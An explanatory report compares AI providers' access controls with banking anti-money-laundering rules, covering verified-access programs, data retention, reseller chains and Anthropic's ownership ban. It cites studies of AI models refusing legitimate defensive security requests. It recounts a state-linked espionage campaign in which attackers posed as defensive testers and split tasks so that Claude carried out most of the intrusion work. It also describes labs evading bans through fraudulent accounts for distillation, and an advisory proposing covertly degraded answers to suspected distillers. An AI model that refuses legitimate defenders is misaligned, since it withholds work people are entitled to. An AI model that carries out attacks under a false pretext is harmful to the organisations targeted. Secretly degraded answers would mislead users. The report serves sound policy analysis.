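# Customer-based and capability-based triggers for extra scrutiny of AI access

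## What starts extra scrutiny, and what an AI customer can be granted

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to AI models, but they do not give every customer the same access. Most people can simply sign up, but for some models and some kinds of work, the company first asks for a passport, a business registration or proof of professional standing, and it may monitor the customer more closely afterwards. The usual model for such graduated checks is banking, where anti-money-laundering rules require banks to check some customers more closely than others. An AI company that wants a similar system has to decide whether to base extra scrutiny on facts about the customer, on what the customer wants, or on both.

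Cybersecurity shows why the choice is hard. Suppose a hospital's security team learns of a flaw in the software that holds its patient records. Installing the fix means taking the system down for a night, so the team first asks an AI model to help confirm that an attacker could exploit the flaw on the version the hospital runs. A criminal who wants to lock those records and demand a ransom needs the same confirmation, can ask for it in the same words, and would find a correct answer just as useful.

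Security people call such a request dual use because it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the request alone does not show which the sender intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step in responsible patching or in a break-in. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) gives an example from biology, the question of which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. It looks like ordinary immunology, but someone who wants a virus that escapes the immune system could ask it as one of a series of harmless-looking questions.

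Asking senders to explain themselves does not work well, because an attacker needs only to find an explanation that the model accepts. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) compared two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage, including extracting secrets and deleting the audit logs. Three leading models refused one version and carried out the other, though only the preamble differed.

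Honestly telling a model that you have permission can make it more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a defensive purpose. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague non-answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned permission, for instance by saying the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when making sensitive requests, which would explain part of the gap. But when the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the mention, the rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the mention itself seems to have caused some of the refusals. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may react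 differently. A model that believed every such statement would be no safer, however, because criminals can make the same claim.

A provider can tell from the text of a request how much is at stake. Linder and colleagues set out a scale on which a customer asks a model to check a program for syntax errors, then to look for common security flaws, then to write an exploit for any flaw it finds, and finally to search the internet for vulnerable targets and attack them. They argue that refusals should be based on this technical substance and not on stated purpose. The hospital's request sits fairly high on the scale, because confirming that a flaw is exploitable often means writing something close to a working exploit. But the provider still cannot tell from the text whether the request came from the hospital or the criminal.

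### Triggers and checks

In customer due diligence, a bank identifies the customer, verifies the identity and finds out what the relationship is for. The process has three levels. Standard due diligence applies in ordinary cases. Where the risk is low, the bank may use the simplified level and, for example, update its records less often. Where the risk is high, it must use the enhanced level, which can mean asking where the customer's money comes from and having a senior manager approve the account. The scheme follows the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules. FATF (2012) leaves countries to adapt the measures to their circumstances, and its lists of risk factors help banks choose a level. AI companies have adopted some of this vocabulary. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names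 "strong KYC", short for "know your customer", among the methods for deciding who can use more advanced capabilities.

Any such scheme has a trigger, which is the fact that starts the extra scrutiny, and a check, which is what the company then examines. People often confuse the two. For example, a bank might examine a customer's payslips and tax returns because the customer wants to send a large sum abroad, so the trigger is the payment even though the documents are about the customer.

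Triggers for extra scrutiny of AI access come in two basic kinds. A customer trigger depends on the customer's identity, location, ownership, occupation or record. A capability trigger depends on what the company would be granting, such as a stronger model or weaker filtering. Anthropic tells its users that they may have to verify their identity "when accessing certain capabilities". This is a capability trigger, but the check itself covers only the user's identity, using a government photo ID and sometimes a picture of the user's face.

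Exploit confirmation follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists exploit validation among the work that the company's safeguards may block. It is a verified-access program, which gives users who pass stated checks functions that the general public does not get. The hospital's team would be blocked because of what it asked for, and would get past the block by proving who it is and describing its work. Wybitul proposes something similar for biology, in which software sorts the model's answers into categories and then looks up the user's credentials. Basic knowledge would stay open to all, while gene-editing protocols would require an ID and the viral protein question would require a biosafety certificate.

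A capability trigger usually still leads to a check on the customer. A company that says it looks at capabilities and one that says it looks at customers may ask for the same passport, but they differ in who has to show it and when. The main question is therefore often which requests deserve a check, and the answer depends partly on how demanding the check is. Wybitul puts the cost of an ID check at under two dollars per user, paid once, so a provider could ask nearly everyone for ID, but if it required a biosafety certificate from everyone with a biology question, it would turn away most students.

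Some capability triggers lead to scrutiny of what customers do with a model, whoever they are. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists models that the company has singled out because they are substantially more capable than earlier ones and would create elevated risk in the wrong hands. By default, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days, and automated systems scan them for harmful content.

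### What access consists of

"Access to an AI model" covers several things a provider can grant, and the provider can vary them more or less separately. Some are easier to take back than others.

Model strength is the most familiar trigger for extra scrutiny. Stronger models do harder work with less help, and OpenAI describes a move from models that complete a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days. A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster over safety or compliance concerns. The provider cannot take back work the model has already done, so a customer who has obtained an exploit still has it after the account closes.

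The level of safety filtering determines how much of that strength a customer can use. Providers use safety classifiers, separate systems that read requests or answers and block those in forbidden or restricted categories. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, questions on some topics went to a weaker model instead, which happened on average in under 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. A customer with reduced filtering therefore gets more answers from the same underlying model. The provider can restore the filters at any time, and Anthropic's verification program allows the company to narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees violations of its policies.

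In practice, a model's strength and its filtering can be hard to separate. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4, to refuse less security work, so the permissiveness is built into the model itself. The same training gave it new abilities, including taking apart compiled software without the source code. A customer approved for that model gets both looser limits and a more capable tool.

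Fine-tuning rights let a customer train an existing model further on the customer's own data. A hospital might use them to teach a model its record formats, while another customer might train a model to stop refusing requests. If the provider hosts the tuned model, it can end both the customer's right to train and the customer's use of the model. OpenAI is now winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped new training by organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the right to start new training on January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

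Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run it, alter it and pass it on without the developer, so a customer with the weights also controls filtering, fine-tuning and who can monitor the model's use. The provider cannot take back this control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of weights irreversible. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the usual protections, such as content classifiers and the enforcement of usage policies, offer no reliable assurance for a model that people can download. Both works discuss weights open to everyone. A provider that licensed weights to a single customer could end the contract or go to court, but it could not turn off the copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for sorting AI systems into tiers, would offer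 the most capable ones only through hosted interfaces or access agreements, with identity checks, logging and revocable access.

The last component is whether the provider can see how the customer uses the model. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's requests and answers, so it cannot review them later. This confidentiality matters a good deal to a hospital, but it means the provider can't see patterns across requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each attempt may look like an isolated oddity, and only the whole series reveals the attack. A provider can withdraw zero data retention, as Anthropic did for many customers of its strongest models in June 2026, but it can then review only future requests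 because it did not store the earlier ones.

AI companies can also have more or less visibility into what customers do. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that Anthropic was backing away from its retention rule after businesses objected. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's list of covered models, which has entries from November, still sets 30-day retention as the default. But for a limited time, eligible organizations can use the Fable models with zero data retention in their own internal applications, while the real-time classifiers stay on. Anthropic is also introducing a system that combines automated monitoring with storage in customer-controlled cloud infrastructure. Willing also reported that OpenAI has announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining prompts and outputs.

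Customers who want fewer filters may have to accept more monitoring. OpenAI warns that access to its more permissive cybersecurity models may come with limits on zero data retention, especially when customers use the models through another company's platform and OpenAI knows less about the user and their purpose. Anthropic requires data retention for members of its verification program, except for internal use by organizations that already have an exemption.

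### Three designs

A provider can base its rules on a customer trigger, a capability trigger, or a combined trigger. With a combined trigger, the level of scrutiny depends on both the customer and what the provider would grant. The examples in the table are invented.

| Design | What sets the level of scrutiny | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customer trigger | Who is asking | A provider examines the owners of every company based in a certain tax haven, including one that only wants its letters proofread. |
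| Capability trigger | What the provider would grant | Anyone who wants help confirming exploits, hospital or hobbyist, must show a photo ID and describe the work. |
| Combined trigger | Both together | To get help confirming exploits, a long-established hospital gives its registration number. A firm founded last month must also supply client references and wait for a human reviewer. Neither faces a check for ordinary coding help. |

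The capability and combined designs are easy to confuse because both usually involve looking at the customer. One way to tell them apart is to compare how they treat the same request from different customers. Under a capability trigger, the hospital and the criminal face the same check, even if only the hospital can pass it, while under a combined trigger they may face different checks. A customer trigger can be identified by varying the request instead, since the company in the tax haven gets the same scrutiny whether it wants proofreading or an exploit.

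## How anti-money-laundering rules combine customer and product triggers

Anti-money-laundering rules base extra checks on both the customer and the product, but people often describe them as if a bank sorted customers into low-, medium- and high-risk groups and checked everyone in a group alike. The names "customer due diligence" and "know your customer" encourage this reading, and officials sometimes write the same way. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice*, which advises British firms on high-risk countries, calls for the level of enhanced checks to match the risk "attributed to the customer". Because the rules also consider the product, banking is a precedent for AI companies that look at what the customer would get as well as for those that look at who is asking.

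Some of FATF's rules depend on the customer alone, while others depend on the account, service or payment the customer wants. The latter are product triggers, the banking counterpart of capability triggers. In most cases a bank has to consider both the customer and the product.

### How a bank judges risk

FATF's Recommendation 10 contains the rules on customer due diligence, and an Interpretive Note explains how to apply them. The Note lists examples of higher risk in paragraph 15 and examples of lower risk in paragraph 17, under the same three headings.

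| Risk factor | Examples of higher risk | Examples of lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Non-residents; businesses that handle a lot of cash; companies whose registered shareholders hold the shares for someone else | Banks under effective supervision; companies listed on a stock exchange; public administrations |
| Country | Weak controls on money laundering; international sanctions; significant corruption | Effective controls; little corruption |
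| Product, service, transaction or delivery channel | Private banking for wealthy clients; anonymous transactions; payments from unknown third parties | Life insurance with low premiums; certain pensions; accounts with limited functions for people who would otherwise have none |

The country heading covers both kinds of facts. A customer may live in a country with weak controls, or may live elsewhere and want to send money there.

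In paragraph 14, FATF says these examples are for guidance only, so a bank need not treat every non-resident or every busy restaurant as high-risk. But once it finds the risk is high, it must apply enhanced measures, which leaves it discretion mainly in assessing the risk.

Paragraph 19 adds facts that can raise or lower the risk "singly or in combination", such as the purpose of an account and the size of the transactions. For example, one non-resident customer might be a student who opens a basic account to receive a scholarship, and another might be an investor who wants private banking and expects large payments from companies the bank has never heard of. A sensible bank would look much harder at the investor. This is a combined trigger, but FATF provides no formula for it, so the bank has to work out the combination itself.

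The examples can also go out of date. The higher-risk list used to include all business in which the customer and the bank never meet. FATF (2025) limited this example to cases without appropriate safeguards, because remote business had become standard in many countries and digital identity systems could reduce the risk. AI companies meet very few of their customers in person, so nearly all AI access would have looked potentially higher-risk under the old wording.

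### Triggers that leave the bank no choice

In a few situations, FATF requires extra scrutiny regardless of the bank's own assessment. Recommendation 12 deals with politically exposed persons, people who hold or have held prominent public positions and might therefore have taken bribes or stolen public money. If a customer is a foreign politically exposed person, the bank must get senior management's approval, take reasonable steps to establish where the person's wealth and funds come from, and monitor the relationship more closely. The rule also covers family members and close associates. It is a customer trigger because it applies whether a minister wants to open a small savings account or move millions.

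For politicians from its own country, a bank must take reasonable steps to identify them, but it needs to apply the additional measures only if the business relationship is higher-risk. A domestic minister with an ordinary salary account may therefore face only standard checks. The same FATF recommendation thus uses a customer trigger for foreign officials and a combined trigger for domestic ones.

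Recommendation 13 covers cross-border correspondent banking, in which a bank in one country provides services, such as foreign-currency payments, to a bank in another. Before starting the relationship, the providing bank must examine the other bank's reputation, supervision and anti-money-laundering controls, and its senior management must approve. FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016) explains that cross-border relationships carry more inherent risk than domestic ones. Simplified checks are never appropriate for cross-border relationships that involve payments for third parties.

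This rule is the clearest evidence that the level of scrutiny depends on more than the customer. FATF gives a well-supervised bank as an example of a low-risk customer. But if the same bank asks for cross-border correspondent services, it must go through additional checks, however good its record. Its record can only affect how deep the checks go.

Under Recommendation 19, banks must apply enhanced due diligence to business relationships and transactions with people and firms from countries for which FATF calls for it. The Government of Bermuda's *AML-ATF Ministerial Advisory* (2026) reproduces the list of June 19, 2026, in which FATF also calls for countermeasures in the most serious cases. The listed countries are Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to ID-Pal (2026), a company that sells identity checks. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) contains a longer "grey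 list" of countries that are still fixing weaknesses in their systems. FATF explicitly does not call for enhanced due diligence on those countries, though a bank may treat grey-listing as one risk factor.

Recommendation 15 requires banks to assess the risks of new products, business practices and technologies before launching them, and to take steps to manage those risks. This duty does not by itself trigger extra checks on any particular customer, but it means that a bank should already know which features of a product are dangerous when the first customer asks for it. An AI company follows the same order when it assesses a model before release and then decides who may use it.

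In its correspondent banking guidance, FATF declines to give a conclusive list of high-risk relationships, though banks might have welcomed the certainty of more fixed triggers. It argues that no list would suit every relationship, and that a bank has to weigh risk factors together with the safeguards already in place. A list could also encourage box-ticking and lead banks to drop whole groups of customers. AI companies face the same choice between fixed triggers and case-by-case judgment. Customers can see from a published rule what will trigger scrutiny, but the rule also catches harmless cases and shows attackers what to avoid.

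### Smaller accounts, fewer documents

Product triggers are used mainly to reduce scrutiny where the risk is low. Under Recommendation 10, a person without an account who makes a one-off transaction generally needs no due diligence until the amount passes 15,000 dollars or euros, although wire transfers have separate rules and any suspicion of crime removes the exemption. The low-risk insurance in paragraph 17 is a life policy with a premium below 1,000 dollars or euros a year, or below 2,500 in a single payment. The pensions on the list take contributions straight from wages and do not let members transfer their rights. Such products are lower risk whoever holds them because they are a poor way to move criminal money.

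Paragraph 21 goes further and lets a bank delay part of the check. For a low-risk account, the bank can verify the customer's identity after the account opens, for instance with verification triggered once transactions rise above a set amount.

Mexico has a tiered system of accounts based on this principle. According to Diario Oficial de la Federación (2011), the official gazette, the central bank and the banking regulator had first created a wider range of low-risk accounts. The anti-money-laundering rules then needed simpler identification requirements to support the purpose of those products. So the authorities decided what the accounts could do, then set identification requirements to match.

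El Cronista's *Alerta tarjetas de débito* describes four levels of bank account, with limits set in UDIs, an accounting unit that follows inflation. Level 1 has the fewest requirements and a limit of 1,000 UDIs. Level 2 allows 3,000 UDIs and requires documents such as proof of address. Level 3 has a stricter opening procedure. Level 4 requires a full customer file and has no such limit. Someone who starts at Level 1 and later needs a larger account must supply more documents, even though nothing about the person has changed.

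This is the closest financial parallel to verified access to AI. In both cases, a person can start with a restricted service and little paperwork, but must provide more proof to get a less restricted one. The provider does not need to suspect anyone to ask for this proof, and people who keep the basic service never have to provide it.

In June 2026, Mexico's central bank announced a new account level that departs from the simple pattern of requiring more documents for higher limits. The bankers' association ABM (2026) describes "Level 2 Bis" as an account for small businesses that can receive up to 15,000 UDIs a month. That is about 132,000 pesos, according to the Secretaría de Finanzas de Guanajuato (2026), a state finance ministry, and five times the limit for Level 2. Yet a shopkeeper can open the account online with an official ID and proof of address, without a tax number. A July resolution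 in the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2026) gives banks eighteen months to adapt.

Part of the explanation is that no more than 3,000 of the 15,000 UDIs may arrive in cash. This cash cap equals the Level 2 limit, so the additional money has to come through electronic payments, which leave a record. The rule also combines a type of customer, the small business, with a restriction on the product. An AI company could similarly let a customer do more with modest proof of identity, as long as the company can review the use. Customers who need confidentiality, such as the hospital with the vulnerable patient records, would find that offer less attractive than a shopkeeper finds Level 2 Bis.

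Tiered accounts also have critics. In 2025, FATF updated its guidance on financial inclusion to support "proportionate, risk-based approaches" and broadened its definition of inclusion to cover active use of suitable services as well as access to them. CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* welcomes this, but warns about tiers so restrictive that people enter the financial system only to get poor service. For example, a person can have an account but be unable to receive a month's income through it. A verified-access program could fail in the same way if an independent security researcher can easily get the basic tier but can't get the access that important work requires, because they have no employer to vouch for them.

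### Customers the bank has never met

Tiered accounts are designed for providers that deal directly with users. But AI companies also sell through cloud platforms and other software firms, and in those cases the developer may know the intermediary well but know very little about the user. Banks have long had the same problem in correspondent banking. For example, a furniture maker in Kenya might pay a supplier in Texas in dollars. The furniture maker's bank, which FATF calls the respondent, sends the payment through its account at an American bank, the correspondent. The American bank is then moving money for someone who isn't its customer.

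FATF requires the correspondent to perform due diligence on the respondent bank, but not on the furniture maker. FATF states this several times in its guidance because the phrase "know your customer's customer" had caused confusion. The correspondent identifies the bank and its owners, finds out what types of customers it serves and what volume of payments to expect, and looks for past investigations. It also reviews the bank's controls and confirms that someone independent audits them. In higher-risk cases it might interview the compliance staff or visit the bank.

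The correspondent then monitors the payments. If one looks unusual, the correspondent asks the respondent about it. The questions can include how long the furniture maker has been a customer, who owns the business and why it made the payment. The payment thus triggers questions about a business that the correspondent had no duty to check at the start. FATF says this still does not amount to due diligence on the respondent's customer.

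How much the correspondent must know also depends on how directly outsiders can use its service. In the simplest arrangement, the respondent's customers give instructions to their own bank, which passes them on. In a nested relationship, other banks reach the correspondent through the respondent. The correspondent must know that these banks exist, where they do business and how the respondent controls them. It must also have ways to detect nested relationships the respondent has not disclosed. In a payable-through account, the respondent's customers use the correspondent's account directly, for example to write checks. The correspondent must be able to identify the ultimate user. It must also satisfy itself that the respondent has done sufficient due diligence on these customers and can supply the information on request.

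These arrangements have close counterparts in AI. A software firm might use a model inside a program that only summarizes invoices, so its customers never write their own instructions to the model. A platform that sells access to another reseller creates a nested relationship. If a platform passes on whatever its users type, it resembles a bank that offers payable-through accounts, and FATF's approach would call for knowing more about those users. This suggests that an AI company should ask an intermediary who its customers are and what they will be able to do with the model. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has specific rules for firms that resell access.

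A correspondent bank has some advantages over an AI developer. Payment messages are supposed to name the sender and the recipient, while a prompt that arrives through a platform may carry no information about its author. The bank can also review a suspicious payment later, and it normally requests information after the payment has gone through. Under zero data retention, an AI company has no stored prompt or answer to review. If the answer contained a working exploit, the user would already have it by the time the reseller identified them, even if the reseller replied quickly.

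Banks have also cut off some intermediaries altogether. A report on correspondent banking from the BIS, an organization of central banks, found that banks cited rising costs and uncertainty about how far to check their customers' customers among their main reasons. The respondent banks they dropped included those that brought in too little business to cover the cost of compliance. FATF uses the term "de-risking" for dropping whole countries or classes of customers to avoid risk that banks could have managed. It worries that de-risking pushes payments into less regulated channels, where they are harder to monitor. But its guidance also lists low profits, sanctions and fear of penalties as causes, so clearer due diligence rules alone would not bring all the services back.

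An AI company could react the same way to a vague duty to know every end user. It might keep a few large platforms and drop the small resellers, including some that serve hospitals or schools. Some of their users would probably move to models that anyone can download, where no provider monitors them. FATF's division of labor avoids part of this problem by making the intermediary responsible for its own customers and the correspondent bank responsible for checking the intermediary. This works only if the intermediary is competent and honest, so the correspondent bank has to keep checking that it is.

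### Limits without a unit

AI companies can copy much of this system, though the numerical limit is hard to copy. They can assess a model before launch, set a few triggers in advance, leave other cases to judgment, and offer a restricted service that requires little proof of identity.

Mexico can write a deposit limit of "3,000 UDIs" into a rule, and a bank's software can reject any deposit that exceeds it. The limit also makes laundering harder, because moving a large fortune through accounts this small would take a great many of them. Every bank measures money the same way, and a bank that suspects a customer of splitting up a large sum can add the deposits together. Money is still an imperfect measure of danger, even in banking, since a terrorist attack can cost very little.

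AI capability has no agreed unit of this kind. A company can count a customer's requests or the amount of text a model produces, but neither measures how much harm the customer could do. A thousand requests to proofread letters may be harmless, while a single answer may contain a working exploit. Linder and colleagues' scale for security requests ranks the exploit above a check for common flaws, but it doesn't specify how many checks would equal one exploit. A company also can't add up a series of harmless-looking biology questions the way a bank adds up deposits, because the danger depends on how the answers fit together.

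AI companies therefore have to define their tiers by type of work or by particular models, and these boundaries require more judgment than a sum of money. A bank can calculate whether a deposit takes an account past its limit, but a safety classifier for identifying exploit validation will sometimes block a defender or let an attacker through. The boundaries also need frequent revision. Mexico's limits keep roughly the same purchasing power because the UDI follows inflation, but AI companies have no index for measuring how far out of date a tier has become as models improve.

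## Anthropic's location and ownership rules, and customers who hide who they are

Anthropic refuses customers in certain countries, and companies controlled from those countries, whichever model they want and whatever they want it for. Because this rule depends only on the customer, applying it doesn't require a unit of capability. It is harsher than most comparable banking rules. FATF's list of high-risk countries leads first to enhanced due diligence, which an honest customer can get through, rather than to refusal.

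### Who owns the customer

Before September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already couldn't buy Anthropic's services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in another country and buy access there. On September 4, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations controlled through ownership from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organization more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered in such regions. The Decoder reported that the change could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

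Anthropic will not serve a Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai company, even if all the firm's staff and customers are in Singapore. If the Shanghai company owned 40%, the firm would pass the ownership test, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Shanghai company controlled it some other way, such as through special voting rights. Longer ownership chains are harder to judge. If the Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore firm, it controls both companies, but multiplying the stakes gives it only 36% of the Singapore firm. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for calculating ownership through such chains, though its general wording about control would probably cover this one.

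Anthropic gave several reasons. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and managers abroad may be unable to refuse. Subsidiaries could build products that end up serving the military. They could also use Claude for distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American and allied companies.

The argument about legal compulsion fits a customer trigger best, because a government's power over a company does not depend on which model the company uses. The worries about military use and distillation depend more on which model Anthropic would be providing, since a weak model is less useful to an army or a rival lab. They would also support a combined trigger, under which Anthropic withheld its strongest models but kept selling the small ones. The mention of competition suggests a commercial motive as well, although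 the rule loses Anthropic sales, as an executive acknowledged in remarks reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

Concerns about military use have since proved realistic. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

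Even so, the rule shuts out many people who have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic does not claim otherwise. It bases the rule on what a company could be forced to do. If a Chinese health group bought most of a hospital in Malaysia, the hospital would have the same patients and the same flaw in its records software, but its security team would lose access to Claude, and so would the office that used it for letters. The hospital could not regain access by producing documents, because its ownership would not be in dispute.

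Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence of how much harmless work the rule excludes. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. These institutions worry Anthropic most, so the share of harmless work among all excluded users is probably higher.

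### How excluded companies got in

Less than six months after the announcement, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese AI labs had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Distillation is a normal technique that AI companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objected to these campaigns because the labs had no permission and had hidden who they were.

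The labs mostly reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Single requests revealed little. In one typical prompt, the sender asked for careful data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might want, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic traced the campaigns through technical data about the requests, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic learned who these customers were from their behavior, after they had received millions of answers.

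The practice continued after the disclosure. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could match. A company examining these accounts one at a time would have had little reason to worry about most of them.

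By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven labs based in China, which raised the known total again. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) put the volume at nearly 200 million exchanges over five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but there is no sign in the figures that the ownership rule was keeping determined labs out.

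According to Anthropic, resellers often save the conversations that pass through them without the users' knowledge, and labs buy the transcripts. Some labs therefore did not need accounts, and checks on Anthropic's customers cannot reach labs that never open one.

The number of model answers needed can also be small. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to further train one of Alibaba's models. The project was small compared with the campaigns against Claude, so a limit on volume would be unlikely to stop it.

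The campaigns also show that the labs cared about capability, although the rule against them applies regardless of it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people setting up false accounts had exploited those routes most often. Honest students, researchers and founders may therefore face extra checks because of labs abroad that hid who they were.

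### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematic campaigns against American models since late 2024, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. The targets included Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported.

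They were more careful about the role of the Chinese state. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes them as saying that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

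In private, Chinese officials took a somewhat different position. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. The two positions are compatible, since the officials could accept that distillation happens and still deny that it is theft. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the American campaign extends older accusations about stolen technology and is likely to lead to sanctions and export controls aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

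Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The number of exchanges shows how much the labs collected, but not how much their models improved as a result. AsiaOne also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. An effective ban on access would slow Chinese labs considerably if the US official is right, but less if distillation is only one factor among several, and the burden on innocent customers would then be harder to justify.

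In the advisory, the agencies also suggest that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This would affect customers far from China too. The Next Web points out that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way to know. That could be worse than a refusal, because if the hospital's security team is refused, it can ask someone else, but if it gets a deliberately degraded answer, it might conclude that the flaw is harmless and leave it unfixed.

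### A purpose that nobody checked

In mid-September 2025, less than two weeks after announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude to break into organizations' computers. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work, and that the group tried to infiltrate roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

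The operators told Claude that it worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and was helping with defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two tricks, so it is hard to know how much the false story contributed. Claude had no way to call the firm or ask the supposed clients whether they had agreed to a test.

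An attacker can tell the same story as an honest tester, so the company has to check the story against something outside the conversation, such as a contract with the owner of the system under test. Even if the company can't check a customer's statement at first, it can later compare the statement with what the customer does. Banks do this when they ask what an account is for and later look at the payments. In this case, though, the comparison came late. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it identified them, and by then the group had already stolen data.

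### What each fact about a customer establishes

Purpose is the easiest thing to lie about, but every other fact a provider can collect has a weakness too.

| Signal | What it can establish | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | A person with this name exists; with a matching photo of the face, that person probably took part in the check | The document is forged, or a real person goes through the check for someone else |
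| Company registration | A legal entity exists, in a known place and since a known date | The company has no real business, or an impostor uses a real company's details |
| Ownership | Who could control the customer | Registered shareholders hold shares for someone else, or the owners change after the check |
| Payment | Someone could use a working card or account | The card is stolen, or a reseller pays for users it does not disclose |
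| Location | Where the connection appears to come from | The user connects through another country |
| Record | How the customer has behaved so far | New customers have none, and past behavior does not guarantee future behavior |

A false identity is the simplest failure, and better checks can reduce it. A provider can compare a company's registration with its website, its bank account and the people who claim to work there. Each of these may be easy to fake, but making them all agree takes more work, especially across 25,000 accounts. Some facts are also more useful when compared across accounts. A payment card proves little about its user, but when hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers share one, the provider has good reason to look at all of them.

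Borrowed and stolen identities are harder to catch because the information the provider collected at sign-up was true. Anthropic describes criminals who stole AI access keys from companies they had broken into. One used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The rightful customer could have passed every check in the table, and its good record would have made the attacker look more trustworthy. Only a change in how someone used the key could have raised suspicion. Resale creates a similar problem without any theft.

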